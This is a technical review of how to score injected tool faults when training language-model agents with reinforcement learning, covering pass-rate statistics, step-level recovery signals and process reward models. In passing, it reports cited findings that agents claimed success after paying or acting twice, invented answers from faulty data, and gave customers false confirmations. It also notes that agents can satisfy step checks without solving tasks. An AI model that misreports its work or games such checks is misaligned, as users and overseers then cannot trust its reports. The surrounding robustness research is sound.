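# Step-level recovery signals for scoring injected faults in agent training

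## Why scoring a fault by final success takes many rollouts

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or run a program. It reads each result and decides on the next step. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout (some papers say episode). Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each rollout, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

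Tools in training environments mostly work, but outside training, services time out, endpoints disappear and caches return stale values. Some developers therefore use fault injection, which means deliberately placing an error in a tool or environment. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, traces the practice to dependable computing, where engineers have long broken systems on purpose to see how they respond. Kraishan's test software sits between the agent and its tools and injects at most one fault per rollout. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters are called loud faults because they return an explicit error. The fourth type is a quiet fault, in which the tool returns a plausible but wrong value.

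Researchers have since started injecting faults during training as well as testing. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes gradually introducing tool failures during a large model's reinforcement learning. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also trained agents on broken tools. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks and found that faults lowered the pass rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

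A tool can fail in many ways, at many points, and in many tasks, so a training run can't include every combination. Some of them also do harm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which tools failed at random during training. Low failure rates barely changed the final agent, but a 10% rate made it worse on every measure because too few rollouts ended in a success it could learn from. The trainer therefore has to choose which faults to keep, ideally by scoring each fault's informativeness, which is how much the current agent would learn from training on it.

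### The refund agent

In an invented example used from here on, a customer-service agent has to refund a $40 order. It looks up the order, calls the payment tool and gets a timeout. The trainer has set up the fault so that the payment went through but the confirmation was lost. If the agent retries without checking, it pays the customer twice. A sensible agent checks the account first, finds the refund and closes the case. The rollout passes if the customer receives exactly one refund.

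Published tests contain faults similar to this one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulates services in which a request can time out after it has taken effect, and gives the right recovery as "verify, then skip". Across all the faults in that study, agents reported success in 90% of the rollouts in which they had duplicated an action. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) uses an error message that does not show whether the action went through. This error made the weaker models in the comparison fail about a third of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

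The usual way to score an injected fault is by final success, the pass or fail result at the end of a rollout. The trainer runs the agent on the task several times with the fault in place and counts the passes.

### Which faults teach something

The share of rollouts under a given fault that end in final success is the pass rate, p. What p says about informativeness depends on how the agent learns, and many agents now learn by group comparison. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times, often eight, and gives each rollout an advantage:

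advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training pushes the model towards rollouts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Suppose the refund agent pays twice in all eight rollouts. Every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change, even though the fault has exposed a weakness. The model also does not change if the agent checks the account in all eight rollouts. A set of rollouts that all get the same reward is called a zero-variance group.

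Groups whose rollouts all fail or all succeed are common. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) collected 100 groups of eight rollouts, without injected faults, on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. All eight rollouts failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14. Chen and colleagues trained with injected faults in Bench2Robust and put the share of tasks with zero reward variance at 38% when the reward gives no partial credit. Unless the trainer filters out the rollouts from these groups, they still count in the average over the training batch, so they also shrink the update that the useful rollouts produce.

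A common measure of informativeness follows from this. Learnability is p(1−p), where p is the agent's chance of success. It is zero when the agent always fails or always passes, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used it in *No Regrets* to choose training levels for simulated mazes and robot navigation. (Much of the work on choosing training levels instead uses regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.) They justify the formula in three ways. First, the chance of a success to learn from is p and the room for improvement is 1−p, so the product is an expected improvement. Second, earlier work proved that picking the task with the highest p(1−p) is the greedy optimum in two simple learning settings. Third, p(1−p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

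The variance argument applies almost unchanged to language models. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, show that the expected variance of pass-or-fail rewards within a group of g rollouts is p(1−p)(g−1)/g, which is learnability times a constant. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) similarly shows that the training update under a simplified version of GRPO is largest at p = 0.5.

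A fault's learnability depends on the agent. When a request took effect but the reply was lost, the strongest models in Li's study duplicated the request in 0.5% of rollouts and weaker models in 18%. If a duplicate counts as a failure, the learnability is about 0.005 for the strong models and 0.15 for the weak ones. A fault's score therefore becomes outdated as the agent improves.

A score based on final success can also reflect luck rather than anything the agent can learn. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) splits the variance of the reward into a part that comes from the environment's random draws, such as which calls fail, and a part that comes from everything else. If a fault fires at random and the outcome depends mostly on whether it fires, p may be near 0.5 even though the agent has little to learn. Injecting the fault at a fixed point in the rollout, as in the refund example, removes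 most of that problem, but the agent's own randomness remains.

### The sampling arithmetic

The trainer has to estimate p from n rollouts. The standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1−p)/n). If the refund agent checks the account in half of its rollouts, then p = 0.5, and the trainer needs 0.25/0.0025 = 100 rollouts to bring the standard error down to 0.05. With eight rollouts, the standard error is 0.18, and the estimate will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 in 29% of cases.

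Estimating p takes those 100 rollouts, but a trainer who only wants the learnability, p(1−p), can often use fewer. Learnability changes little when p is near 0.5. At p = 0.4 it is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. Small samples are less reliable when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.1 the learnability is 0.09, over a third of the maximum, but eight rollouts all fail 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). The trainer then estimates a learnability of zero and discards a usable fault.

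| Pass rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Chance that 8 rollouts all agree | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.05 in p | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85% | 8 | 149 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 36 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 6% | 84 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% | 100 | 6 |

The first row shows why a small standard error can mislead. Eight rollouts are enough to say that p is close to zero, but it takes about 149 to find out with any confidence that the agent ever succeeds. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight become uniform once p falls below 0.083. To build their training set, they ran sixteen rollouts per programming problem and kept the problems with one to fourteen passes. Even with sixteen rollouts, this filter would discard about 19% of problems with p = 0.1 because every rollout would fail.

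Ranking faults is only somewhat easier than measuring them. A fault with p = 0.3 has more than twice the learnability of one with p = 0.1, yet eight rollouts of each put them in the wrong order 8% of the time and tie them another 16%. In a long list of candidates, some of the faults at the top will be there by chance.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a related task, choosing between written skills (instructions that help an agent). Comparing a single rollout of each skill identified the better of two 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. That task is harder than scoring faults, because skills often differ by only a few points, whereas faults can differ by the whole range from 0 to 1. Still, the result suggests that one or two rollouts per candidate are close to worthless when the differences are small.

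Estimating learnability by plugging the observed pass rate into p(1−p) also introduces a bias. The square of a noisy estimate is on average too large, here by p(1−p)/n, so the estimated learnability is on average 1−1/n times the true value. With eight rollouts, that is 12.5% too low. Multiplying by n/(n−1) corrects the bias. The bias doesn't change the ranking if every fault gets the same number of rollouts, but it matters when some faults get more rollouts than others or when the trainer keeps every fault above a fixed cut-off.

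Setting the sampling temperature to zero should in theory make a model's output repeatable, but it does not remove the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The pass rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup, and pass rates varied even at temperature zero. Each pass rate is an average over 500 tasks, so the result on a single task is far less stable.

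### Subtracting the clean runs

The pass rate under a fault mixes the difficulty of the task with the damage done by the fault. To separate them, a trainer can compare it with the pass rate on clean runs, which are rollouts of the same task with no fault. But the clean pass rate is an estimate too, and the two errors add up:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1−p₀)/n₀)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the pass rate and number of rollouts with the fault, and p₀ and n₀ are the same quantities for clean runs. If both pass rates are near 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 now takes 200 rollouts with the fault and 200 without. Every fault on the same task can share one set of clean runs, which reduces the total number of rollouts.

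In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the disturbances in training harder and more frequent when this difference between clean and disturbed rollouts falls below 0.05. They run 64 rollouts per task, of which at most half are disturbed. With 32 of each and pass rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference on one task is 0.125, two and a half times the threshold. Pooling 32 tasks, the size of their training batch, would reduce it to about 0.02. The pooled estimate is precise enough for deciding when to increase a whole category of noise, but it can't be used to judge a particular fault in a particular task.

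Kraishan's results show how much final states can vary between runs even without a fault. A rollout counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model, but two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Recovery from a missing tool was clearly below that baseline, at 39.9%. Recovery from timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values stayed within run-to-run variation, even with 284 to 379 trials of each. These faults may do little lasting harm, since each fired once and the tool then worked again, but a modest effect would produce much the same results.

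### What the rollouts cost

The extra rollouts hardly matter in simulated mazes. Rutherford and colleagues by default score 5,000 random levels, train for 50 rounds on a buffer of the best 1,000 mixed with fresh random levels, and then score again. Their simulators are so fast that this adds little to the total computing time. Extra rollouts are a bigger problem for language-model agents. In Zhai and Wang's setup, generating rollouts already took about 95% of training time.

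*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair production software with injected faults. The average rollout took 4.0 million tokens and 68 steps, and the mean price per rollout ranged from $0.81 to $6.27 depending on the model. Running 100 rollouts of a single fault would therefore take about 400 million tokens and cost between $81 and $627. Scoring fifty candidate faults this way would cost roughly $4,000 to $31,000, and the trainer would have to pay again once the agent had changed enough to make the scores out of date. These dollar figures are only a rough guide, because a developer training its own model pays for hardware instead of paying list prices, and many training tasks are much shorter. *Incident-Arena* used three trials per setting and lists the resulting wide confidence intervals as a limitation.

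The trainer gets a single pass or fail for those 68 steps. In the refund example, the most informative step comes right after the timeout, when the agent either opens the account or calls the payment tool again. The final verdict may not reflect that choice, because an agent that gave up at the timeout would also leave exactly one refund and pass. A step-level recovery signal is a score for what the agent does after a fault, based on individual steps rather than the final verdict.

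There is some reason to think that step-level signals could score faults with fewer rollouts. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes a training reward based on the share of valid tool calls, which can still rank rollouts when all of them pass or all of them fail. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues found that one check on how agents run their tests had 13 to 57 times less noise than pass-or-fail verdicts. They also warn that an agent can satisfy more such checks without solving more tasks. Neither work scores faults, and no published experiment seems to score the same faults by both step-level signals and final success for a language-model agent. It is therefore unclear how many rollouts step-level signals can replace, and at what risk of keeping the wrong faults.

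## Recording whether the agent noticed, retried sensibly and repaired the state

After a fault, a trainer can record three step-level signals: whether the agent treats the result as a problem (noticing), whether its next action suits the fault (a sensible retry), and whether it leaves the environment in the right condition (repair). Most of the coding rules below come from studies that compare finished models. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues also used a signal of this kind during training. They measured how often the agent handed over tasks that had become impossible and used this to help decide when to introduce harder scenarios, but not to score individual faults.

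### What to log

All three signals start from the same log. The trainer stores every call, result and message in the order the agent received them, along with a private record of which call the fault hit, what the agent was told, and what really happened.

The log also has to record whether the fault fired and whether it changed anything. In Kraishan's trials, timeouts fired 99% of the time, but missing tools fired in only 71% of trials and renamed parameters in 74%, because the agent first had to call the affected tool. Kraishan excluded the trials in which nothing fired. Even a fault that fires can be harmless. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on real files, databases and a local web server. One of their faults returns only part of the data, and in 84 of the 307 rollouts where it fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the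 result had a single row. A trainer who kept such rollouts would credit the agent with handling a fault that had no effect.

### Noticing

Kraishan's study has the most detailed procedure for coding whether the agent noticed a fault. It used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services (file systems, travel booking, share trading and others) run as real programs. It tested three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and a non-reasoning model from the same family. Every model attempted each task twice under each of the four faults and twice with no fault, for 1,440 trials. One pair then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. After Kraishan removed the trials in which the fault never occurred, 1,694 remained.

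Kraishan measured noticing by giving a language model one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and asking whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan did not tell this judge whether a fault was present. The judge also assessed the clean runs, using a call from the middle of each.

Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, where the call had worked properly. Some of the apparent noticing must therefore be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, agents really noticed about (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) = 44% of the quiet faults and, by the same correction, 88% of the loud ones.

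The judge makes mistakes too. One author labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kraishan first tried three categories: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing an oddity but explaining it away. Kappa was only 0.47, mostly because the judge chose "explaining away" where the human chose "acknowledging". With a plain yes-or-no label, the two agreed on 85.9% of trials, a kappa of 0.69. That is good enough to compare groups of trials, but the label on a single rollout is wrong fairly often.

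Kaynar and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked two judge models to sort rollouts into behaviours such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. Kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.91 when the same judges checked the agent's final answer against the known correct one. This is a reason for trainers to ask judges narrow questions with checkable answers wherever possible.

Judging noticing by what an agent writes also misses agents that notice a problem but don't mention it. This may partly explain why reasoning models in Kraishan's study scored 9.3 percentage points lower on noticing than their siblings, even though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Wording is also hard to influence through the prompt. An instruction to check the result of every call changed the noticing score by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, both within chance.

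The trainer can also code noticing from the agent's actions instead of its words, since an agent that doubts a result may fetch it again. In Kaynar and colleagues' rollouts with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulted call at most once in 554 of 609 cases. They infer that agents accepted the bad data, but only 27.8% of those 554 rollouts ended in a made-up answer. In the others, the agent found the right answer or admitted failure, so it may well have noticed the problem without repeating the call. The trainer can use both codes, and should hand-check the rollouts where they disagree.

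### Whether the agent saw any evidence

An agent may be unable to notice a quiet fault until it looks something up. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used simulated airline and retail customer service to record when evidence against a fault first reached the agent and when the agent first used the affected information. In one fault, the booking tool confirms a change to a reservation without making it. Reading the reservation again would reveal the error.

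Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 rollouts. In 17 of these, the agent had already read the unchanged reservation. In 27, it read the reservation only after relying on the confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In the other 57, it never read the reservation. A trainer who codes all 101 as "failed to notice" mixes agents that missed a contradiction in what they had read with agents that had not checked the reservation before relying on the confirmation.

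Whether the agent checks the state depends on the model and the interface. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the information in all 29 of its rollouts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't see it in any of its 30. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation, agents re-read it in 18 of 115 rollouts, down from 61. A low noticing score can therefore reflect a detail of the tool's output that the trainer could easily change.

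Agents can miss an error even when they have seen the evidence of it. One injected fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, but agents used the wrong date in all 149 rollouts.

For quiet faults, the trainer should log when the wrong information arrived, when evidence against it arrived (if ever), and when the agent first acted on or repeated the wrong information. People seem to be able to code these events reliably. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 rollouts, with a kappa of 0.97 on whether the agent had relied on the fault. Automatic labels matched the final human verdict in 111 of the 120. Whether the agent relied on the fault is a narrower question than Kraishan's, since the coder knows which value is wrong and only has to find out whether the agent used it.

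He and colleagues also included a fault only if some permitted sequence of calls would expose it before the agent had to use the information. Trainers should copy this rule, because an agent can't learn to notice an error that none of its tools can reveal.

### What counts as a sensible retry

Whether a retry is sensible depends on facts about the fault that the trainer sets and the agent has to infer. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues fix the most important of these facts in advance by assigning each rollout to one of three scenarios:

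- Retry: the original tool keeps working apart from passing failures, so trying again can succeed.
- Switch: one tool stays blocked for the whole rollout, but another tool can do the same job. For example, the agent can search for a product by name when the tool that returns product details is down.
- No path: every route to the goal stays blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the case to a person.

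Without such control, a trainer can mistake a lucky retry for a good decision. The temporary faults in Kaynar and colleagues' tests clear on a retry with probability one half, so grading a retry by its result marks a sensible choice as wrong half the time. When the fault does happen to clear, this grading also rewards an agent that retries everything. Bench2Robust adds random failures on top of the scenario, but never more than two in a row on the same tool, so a third call to an unblocked tool always goes through.

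The code depends on the scenario. In a retry scenario, the agent earns credit for repeating the call. In a switch scenario, it earns credit for moving to the other tool, and further calls to the blocked one count as wasted. In a no-path scenario, it earns credit for stopping. A grader that only checks whether the task is complete can't give that credit.

However, these scenarios do not cover the refund agent's problem. All six of Bench2Robust's loud errors, including timeouts, prevent the call from running, so retrying after a timeout may be pointless but never pays anybody twice. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) list the correct next action for several kinds of error and warn that a timeout alone doesn't show that a write (a call that changes something) has failed.

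Li builds this uncertainty into the faults. Several of them produce the same timeout message and differ only in whether the request never ran, ran but lost its reply, or is still on its way. One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. The table combines the cases from these three sources.

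| What is true of the fault | Sensible next action | What goes wrong if every retry earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Passing failure, and the call is safe to repeat | Repeat the same call | Nothing |
| The error names a wrong argument | Call again with the corrected value | An identical repeat earns credit |
| The tool is blocked, but an equivalent works | Switch tools | Knocking on a closed door earns credit |
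| No route is left | Stop and tell the user | Giving up correctly earns nothing |
| A write timed out and may have run | Check, then repeat only if it did not run | A double payment earns credit |
| A write timed out and is still on its way | Repeat with the same key, or wait and ask a person | A double payment earns credit |

In the last case, checking first does not help. The agent looks, finds no refund, issues another, and then the first one arrives. The strongest models in Li's study duplicated the action in 56% of these rollouts, but almost never did so when a check could show whether the action had gone through. Li also proves that checking cannot prevent duplicates here unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. Without a key or a known time limit, the most an agent can do is decline to retry and report that the outcome is uncertain. Scoring the duplicate as poor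 judgement therefore blames the agent for a gap in the tool's design.

A program can apply simpler rules to any log, but they can misjudge sensible behavior. Kraishan coded "replanning" whenever the action after a failure used a different tool or different arguments. Under this rule, an agent that correctly repeats a call after a temporary timeout gets no credit. Kraishan coded repetition as three or more calls in a row to the same tool, which occurred in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. Three identical calls in a row occurred in at most 1.8%, so in most of the flagged trials the agent was changing something between attempts. The study doesn't report how often agents call one tool three times in a row when nothing is wrong, which they might do just to send three messages.

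Lia and Dipta use a more informative rule for writes that return an unclear error. They record a "duplicate effect" if the agent repeated a write and it took effect twice, and an "unverified retry" if the agent repeated it without checking but caused no duplicate. The agent took the same risk in both cases, but scoring only by final success would count the rollout with the unverified retry as good. Their grader also records when the agent fails to resend a write that never went through.

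### Scoring the next action from identical starting points

Agents that run freely reach the fault by different routes, so their next actions are hard to compare. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, removed this difference by testing a model from the same starting points before and after reinforcement learning. They used 191 partial rollouts from the Berkeley benchmark that ended in a failed tool call, 100 from the original model and 91 from the trained one. Each model took one action from each starting point. The trained model corrected the failed call in 41.4% of cases and the original in 27.2%. This gap of 14.2 percentage points is about three standard errors (about 4.8 points each) if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

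Each of these scores requires only one action, not a complete rollout. Related experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the step after an error is also the right one to score. On a grid puzzle and a multi-turn programming task, the trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% and 46.8% of ordinary situations, but in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations after a planted mistake. Averaging over all steps would have hidden the improvement. The trained model also finished more tasks from the positions with planted mistakes, 51.3% against 38.6% on the puzzle and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming, so the step-level signal and final success both improved. However, these results compare two versions of a model and don't show that the same signal would rank faults correctly.

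The test has some limits for fault scoring. The agents caused the failed calls themselves, for example by passing an unsupported argument, and the researchers' example came with a visible error. Looking only one action ahead could penalise an agent that first gathers information and then makes the right call. About half of the starting points came from the other model's rollouts, so a trainer who reuses old starting points may be testing the agent in situations it would no longer get into.

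How an error appears in the conversation also affects the agent's next action. Woo and colleagues tested six models on temporary errors. When they left the error inside the tool's result, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When they removed the failed exchange and described the same error in a note next to the user's request, those five almost always acted correctly. The trainer should therefore present every fault the same way, or the scores will partly measure formatting.

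### Repair

Repair is the easiest signal to automate, because a program can compare the environment's state at the end of the rollout with a reference state. The main difficulty is choosing the reference state.

Kraishan's reference was a clean run by the same model, and every stored field had to match. This avoids blaming a model for tasks it can't do anyway, but any harmless difference between the two runs counts as a failure to recover. Agreement between clean runs was 63.3% overall and ranged from 84.4% for the most consistent model to 41.7% for the three least consistent. For those three, even a fault that did no damage would appear to prevent recovery in more than half of the trials.

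The alternative is to write down what the task requires. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents work in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Each agent had to read some files, look through the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. One program checked whether the right issue and report existed and everything else was intact, and separately whether the agent had carried out the required steps and answered in the right format.

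In 318 of 1,879 rollouts, the final state was correct but the agent failed at least one other requirement. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading. Whether these count as failed recoveries depends on what the trainer wants to teach. They shouldn't all be blamed on the fault, because the same thing happened in clean runs. In one set of 32 clean runs with GPT-4.1, every run reached the correct state but 15 failed the remaining checks. Checks on procedure therefore need a baseline from clean runs, as checks on noticing do.

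Gupta also wrote a second checking program that shared no code with the first. The two agreed on all 1,879 rollouts and on 241 made-up cases with known answers. This agreement is far better than that of any of the judges of behaviour above. However, both programs read the same saved observations, so neither would catch an error in how those were collected.

Comparing only the final state misses actions that the agent has undone. Li's grader uses a ledger that lists every effect in order, and it counts an extra charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The customer was still charged twice for a while, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed at all. An agent can also drop a false claim without repairing the state. In He and colleagues' booking test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late had dropped the false claim by the end, but this did not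 undo their earlier actions.

The final state is also little help in scoring faults in information that the agent only reads. Kraishan's wrong values left the stored data intact, so an agent could pass one on to the user and still count as fully recovered. For these faults, the trainer has to check the final answer as well. Kaynar and colleagues did so and found that 38.3% of rollouts with partial data ended in a made-up answer.

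### Does noticing lead to recovery?

If noticing a fault is a proxy for final success, agents that notice one should recover more often. In Kraishan's trials, noticing at first appeared to make no difference, as agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not.

The figures for each fault show why this comparison misleads.

| Condition | Trials | Noticed | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
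|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value (quiet) | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% (of 306) | 63.3% | 0.01 |

The faults the agent noticed were, as a group, harder to deal with than those it missed. Wrong values, which are hard to notice and have little effect on the final state, make up about 66% of the trials in which the agent noticed nothing but only 20% of those in which it noticed the fault. Missing tools, which are easy to notice and hard to overcome, make up 10% of the trials in which the agent noticed nothing and 23% of those in which it noticed the fault.

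If noticing made no difference to recovery from any given fault, the mix of faults alone would produce a recovery rate of 55.1% in the group that noticed and 58.1% in the group that did not, by a rough estimate from the table. The actual rates were almost equal, so noticing was associated with slightly better recovery within fault types, and pooling the fault types hid this.

The association is larger in Kraishan's statistical model. With fault type held fixed, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault (p = .004), which is equivalent to a recovery rate of about 60% rather than 50%. The mix of faults accounts for only about 3 points of this. The rest probably arises because the model also adjusts for which trials share a task.

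Some of the association comes from differences between models. The two Claude models noticed 82% and 88% of faults and recovered in about two thirds of trials, whereas the two DeepSeek models noticed around 80% and recovered in about 40%. Claude's ordinary model was also the most consistent from one clean run to the next, which raises its recovery rate under this measure regardless of how it handles faults. With the model held fixed as well, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, which could be chance (p = .098). Errors in coding noticing or recovery would tend to hide a real link, so the study doesn't show that noticing is useless, but the link it found is too weak to take for granted.

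A trainer scoring faults compares different faults on a single agent, so differences between models don't matter. Noticing was least reliable as a guide to recovery in comparisons between faults. The missing tool was noticed almost as often as the timeout but had by far the lowest recovery rate, while the least noticed fault had the highest. Four faults are too few to settle how noticing and recovery relate in general, but these results are a good reason to compare noticing rates only between faults of the same type.

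Experiments that change the agent's next step have had mixed results. Woo and colleagues added an automatic note after failed calls that described the error and advised the agent what to do. On ToolMaze, another benchmark with broken tools, the note raised success on loud errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, it made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change the final state of a long task.

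### Coding the refund agent by hand

The refund agent might respond to the lost confirmation in at least four ways.

| After the timeout, the agent... | Noticed | Retried | Checked before acting | Refunds ever issued | Refunds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| says that the payment timed out and pays again | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| opens the account, finds the refund and closes the case | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
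| closes the case without comment | No | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| pays again, then opens the account and reverses the extra refund | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |

If a scoring rule gives one point for noticing the fault and one for retrying, the two agents that paid twice get full marks. The agent that handled the fault correctly gets only one point, because it had no reason to retry. Scoring by final success works better, but it still passes the agent that closed the case without checking and the one that paid twice and cleaned up afterwards.

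A better rule gives credit for checking the account before any second payment, and for paying again only if the refund is missing. It counts the refunds in the ledger. Only the agent in the second row meets all these conditions.

Even this rule can reward a habit that suits only one fault. Here, an agent that never retries a payment will leave exactly one refund. The trainer can guard against this by copying Li's design and running a second version of the fault, in which the agent sees the same timeout message but the payment did not go through. In that version, an agent that never retries leaves the customer without a refund, while one that always retries leaves exactly one. Only an agent that checks the account and acts on what it finds handles both versions.

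## Scoring steps with a process reward model

The coding rule for the refund agent works because the trainer knows what should happen after a lost confirmation. Other faults need other rules, and writing and testing one for each of several hundred faults would be a lot of work. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of any rollout without fault-specific rules. It is usually a language model that takes the task, everything that has happened so far and the agent's next step, and returns a number.

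### What a step score can mean

The number means different things in different PRMs:

- Correctness: the step was right, given what came before it.
- Progress: the step made success more likely.
- Value: the agent will probably succeed from here.

A value estimate, written V(s), is the chance that a particular agent will eventually succeed if it continues from situation s. Q(s, a) is the same chance once the agent has chosen action a in that situation. The progress made by the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), also called the advantage.

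A step can score well on one of these and badly on another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that a logically correct step does not always make a correct final answer more likely. A careless step can also have a high value. Closing the refund case without checking has a value close to 1 because the rollout will pass. A value estimate predicts the final verdict, so it misses the same faults the verdict misses.

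Some definitions of correctness rule out any credit for recovery. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which deals with reasoning problems, labels the steps so far as wrong if any of them contains an error, so every label after the first error is also "wrong". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains on the position of the first error, because it is unclear what would make a later step correct. A timeout is not the agent's error, so a PRM of this kind can still give a high score to checking the account. But once the refund agent has paid twice, its score stays low however well it corrects the mistake.

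### Human step labels

The most direct way to build a PRM is to have people label steps and train a model to predict the labels. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and r is the PRM's output between 0 and 1, training minimises the cross-entropy over all steps:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

The output then estimates the chance that a person would call the step correct, which is not the chance that the agent will succeed.

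In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 rollouts of tool-using agents as +1 (helpful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (harmful). Running into a failure outside the agent's control, such as a missing page at a valid address, counts as 0. After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects it, and finding and correcting the mistake gets +1, so the scheme gives credit for recovery. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps (a kappa of 0.77). Repeating a failed action without changing the approach gets −1, which is a poor fit for injected faults because an identical repeat is often the right move after a temporary timeout.

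Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, define an error more narrowly. The step must be a decision that changes something, it must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it must lead away from every path that could still solve the task. They used such labels to train Scout, a fairly small model (4 billion parameters) that writes an analysis of a rollout and gives a verdict on each step. After supervised training, they improved it with GRPO. The reward for analysing a failed rollout was:

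reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised × share of incorrect steps recognised) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

They multiplied the two shares because an average would give 0.5 to a model that calls every step correct. The second term gives the model something to learn from when none of its analyses has caught a mistake yet. Without it, those analyses would form a zero-variance group.

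### Labels from sampled continuations

A trainer can get value labels without annotators by letting the agent continue several times from each step and counting the successes:

label for step i = successful continuations from step i / M

Here M is the number of continuations. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han et al., 2026) used this score directly as a training reward for a model that answers questions about videos, running four continuations from each of up to six steps. Training on this reward alone gave an average accuracy of 59.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for training on final answers. The paper names the computation needed for the continuations as the main limitation and adds that the scores can be noisy. To build a PRM from such scores, the trainer fits a model to them, for instance by minimising the squared error.

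Agent rollouts are longer, so the compute needed grows quickly. Running eight continuations from each step of a 40-step rollout produces 320 partial rollouts. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so together they take roughly as much compute as 160 full rollouts. That is more than the 100 full rollouts needed to measure one fault's pass rate directly, and each label is still based on only eight outcomes. Labelling this way is only worthwhile if the resulting PRM scores many faults.

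Some methods simplify the label to 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is a bad choice for scoring faults. With 16 continuations, a step with a true 10% chance of success gets the label 1 in 81% of cases, so a fault that cuts the chance from 90% to 10% would often leave the label unchanged.

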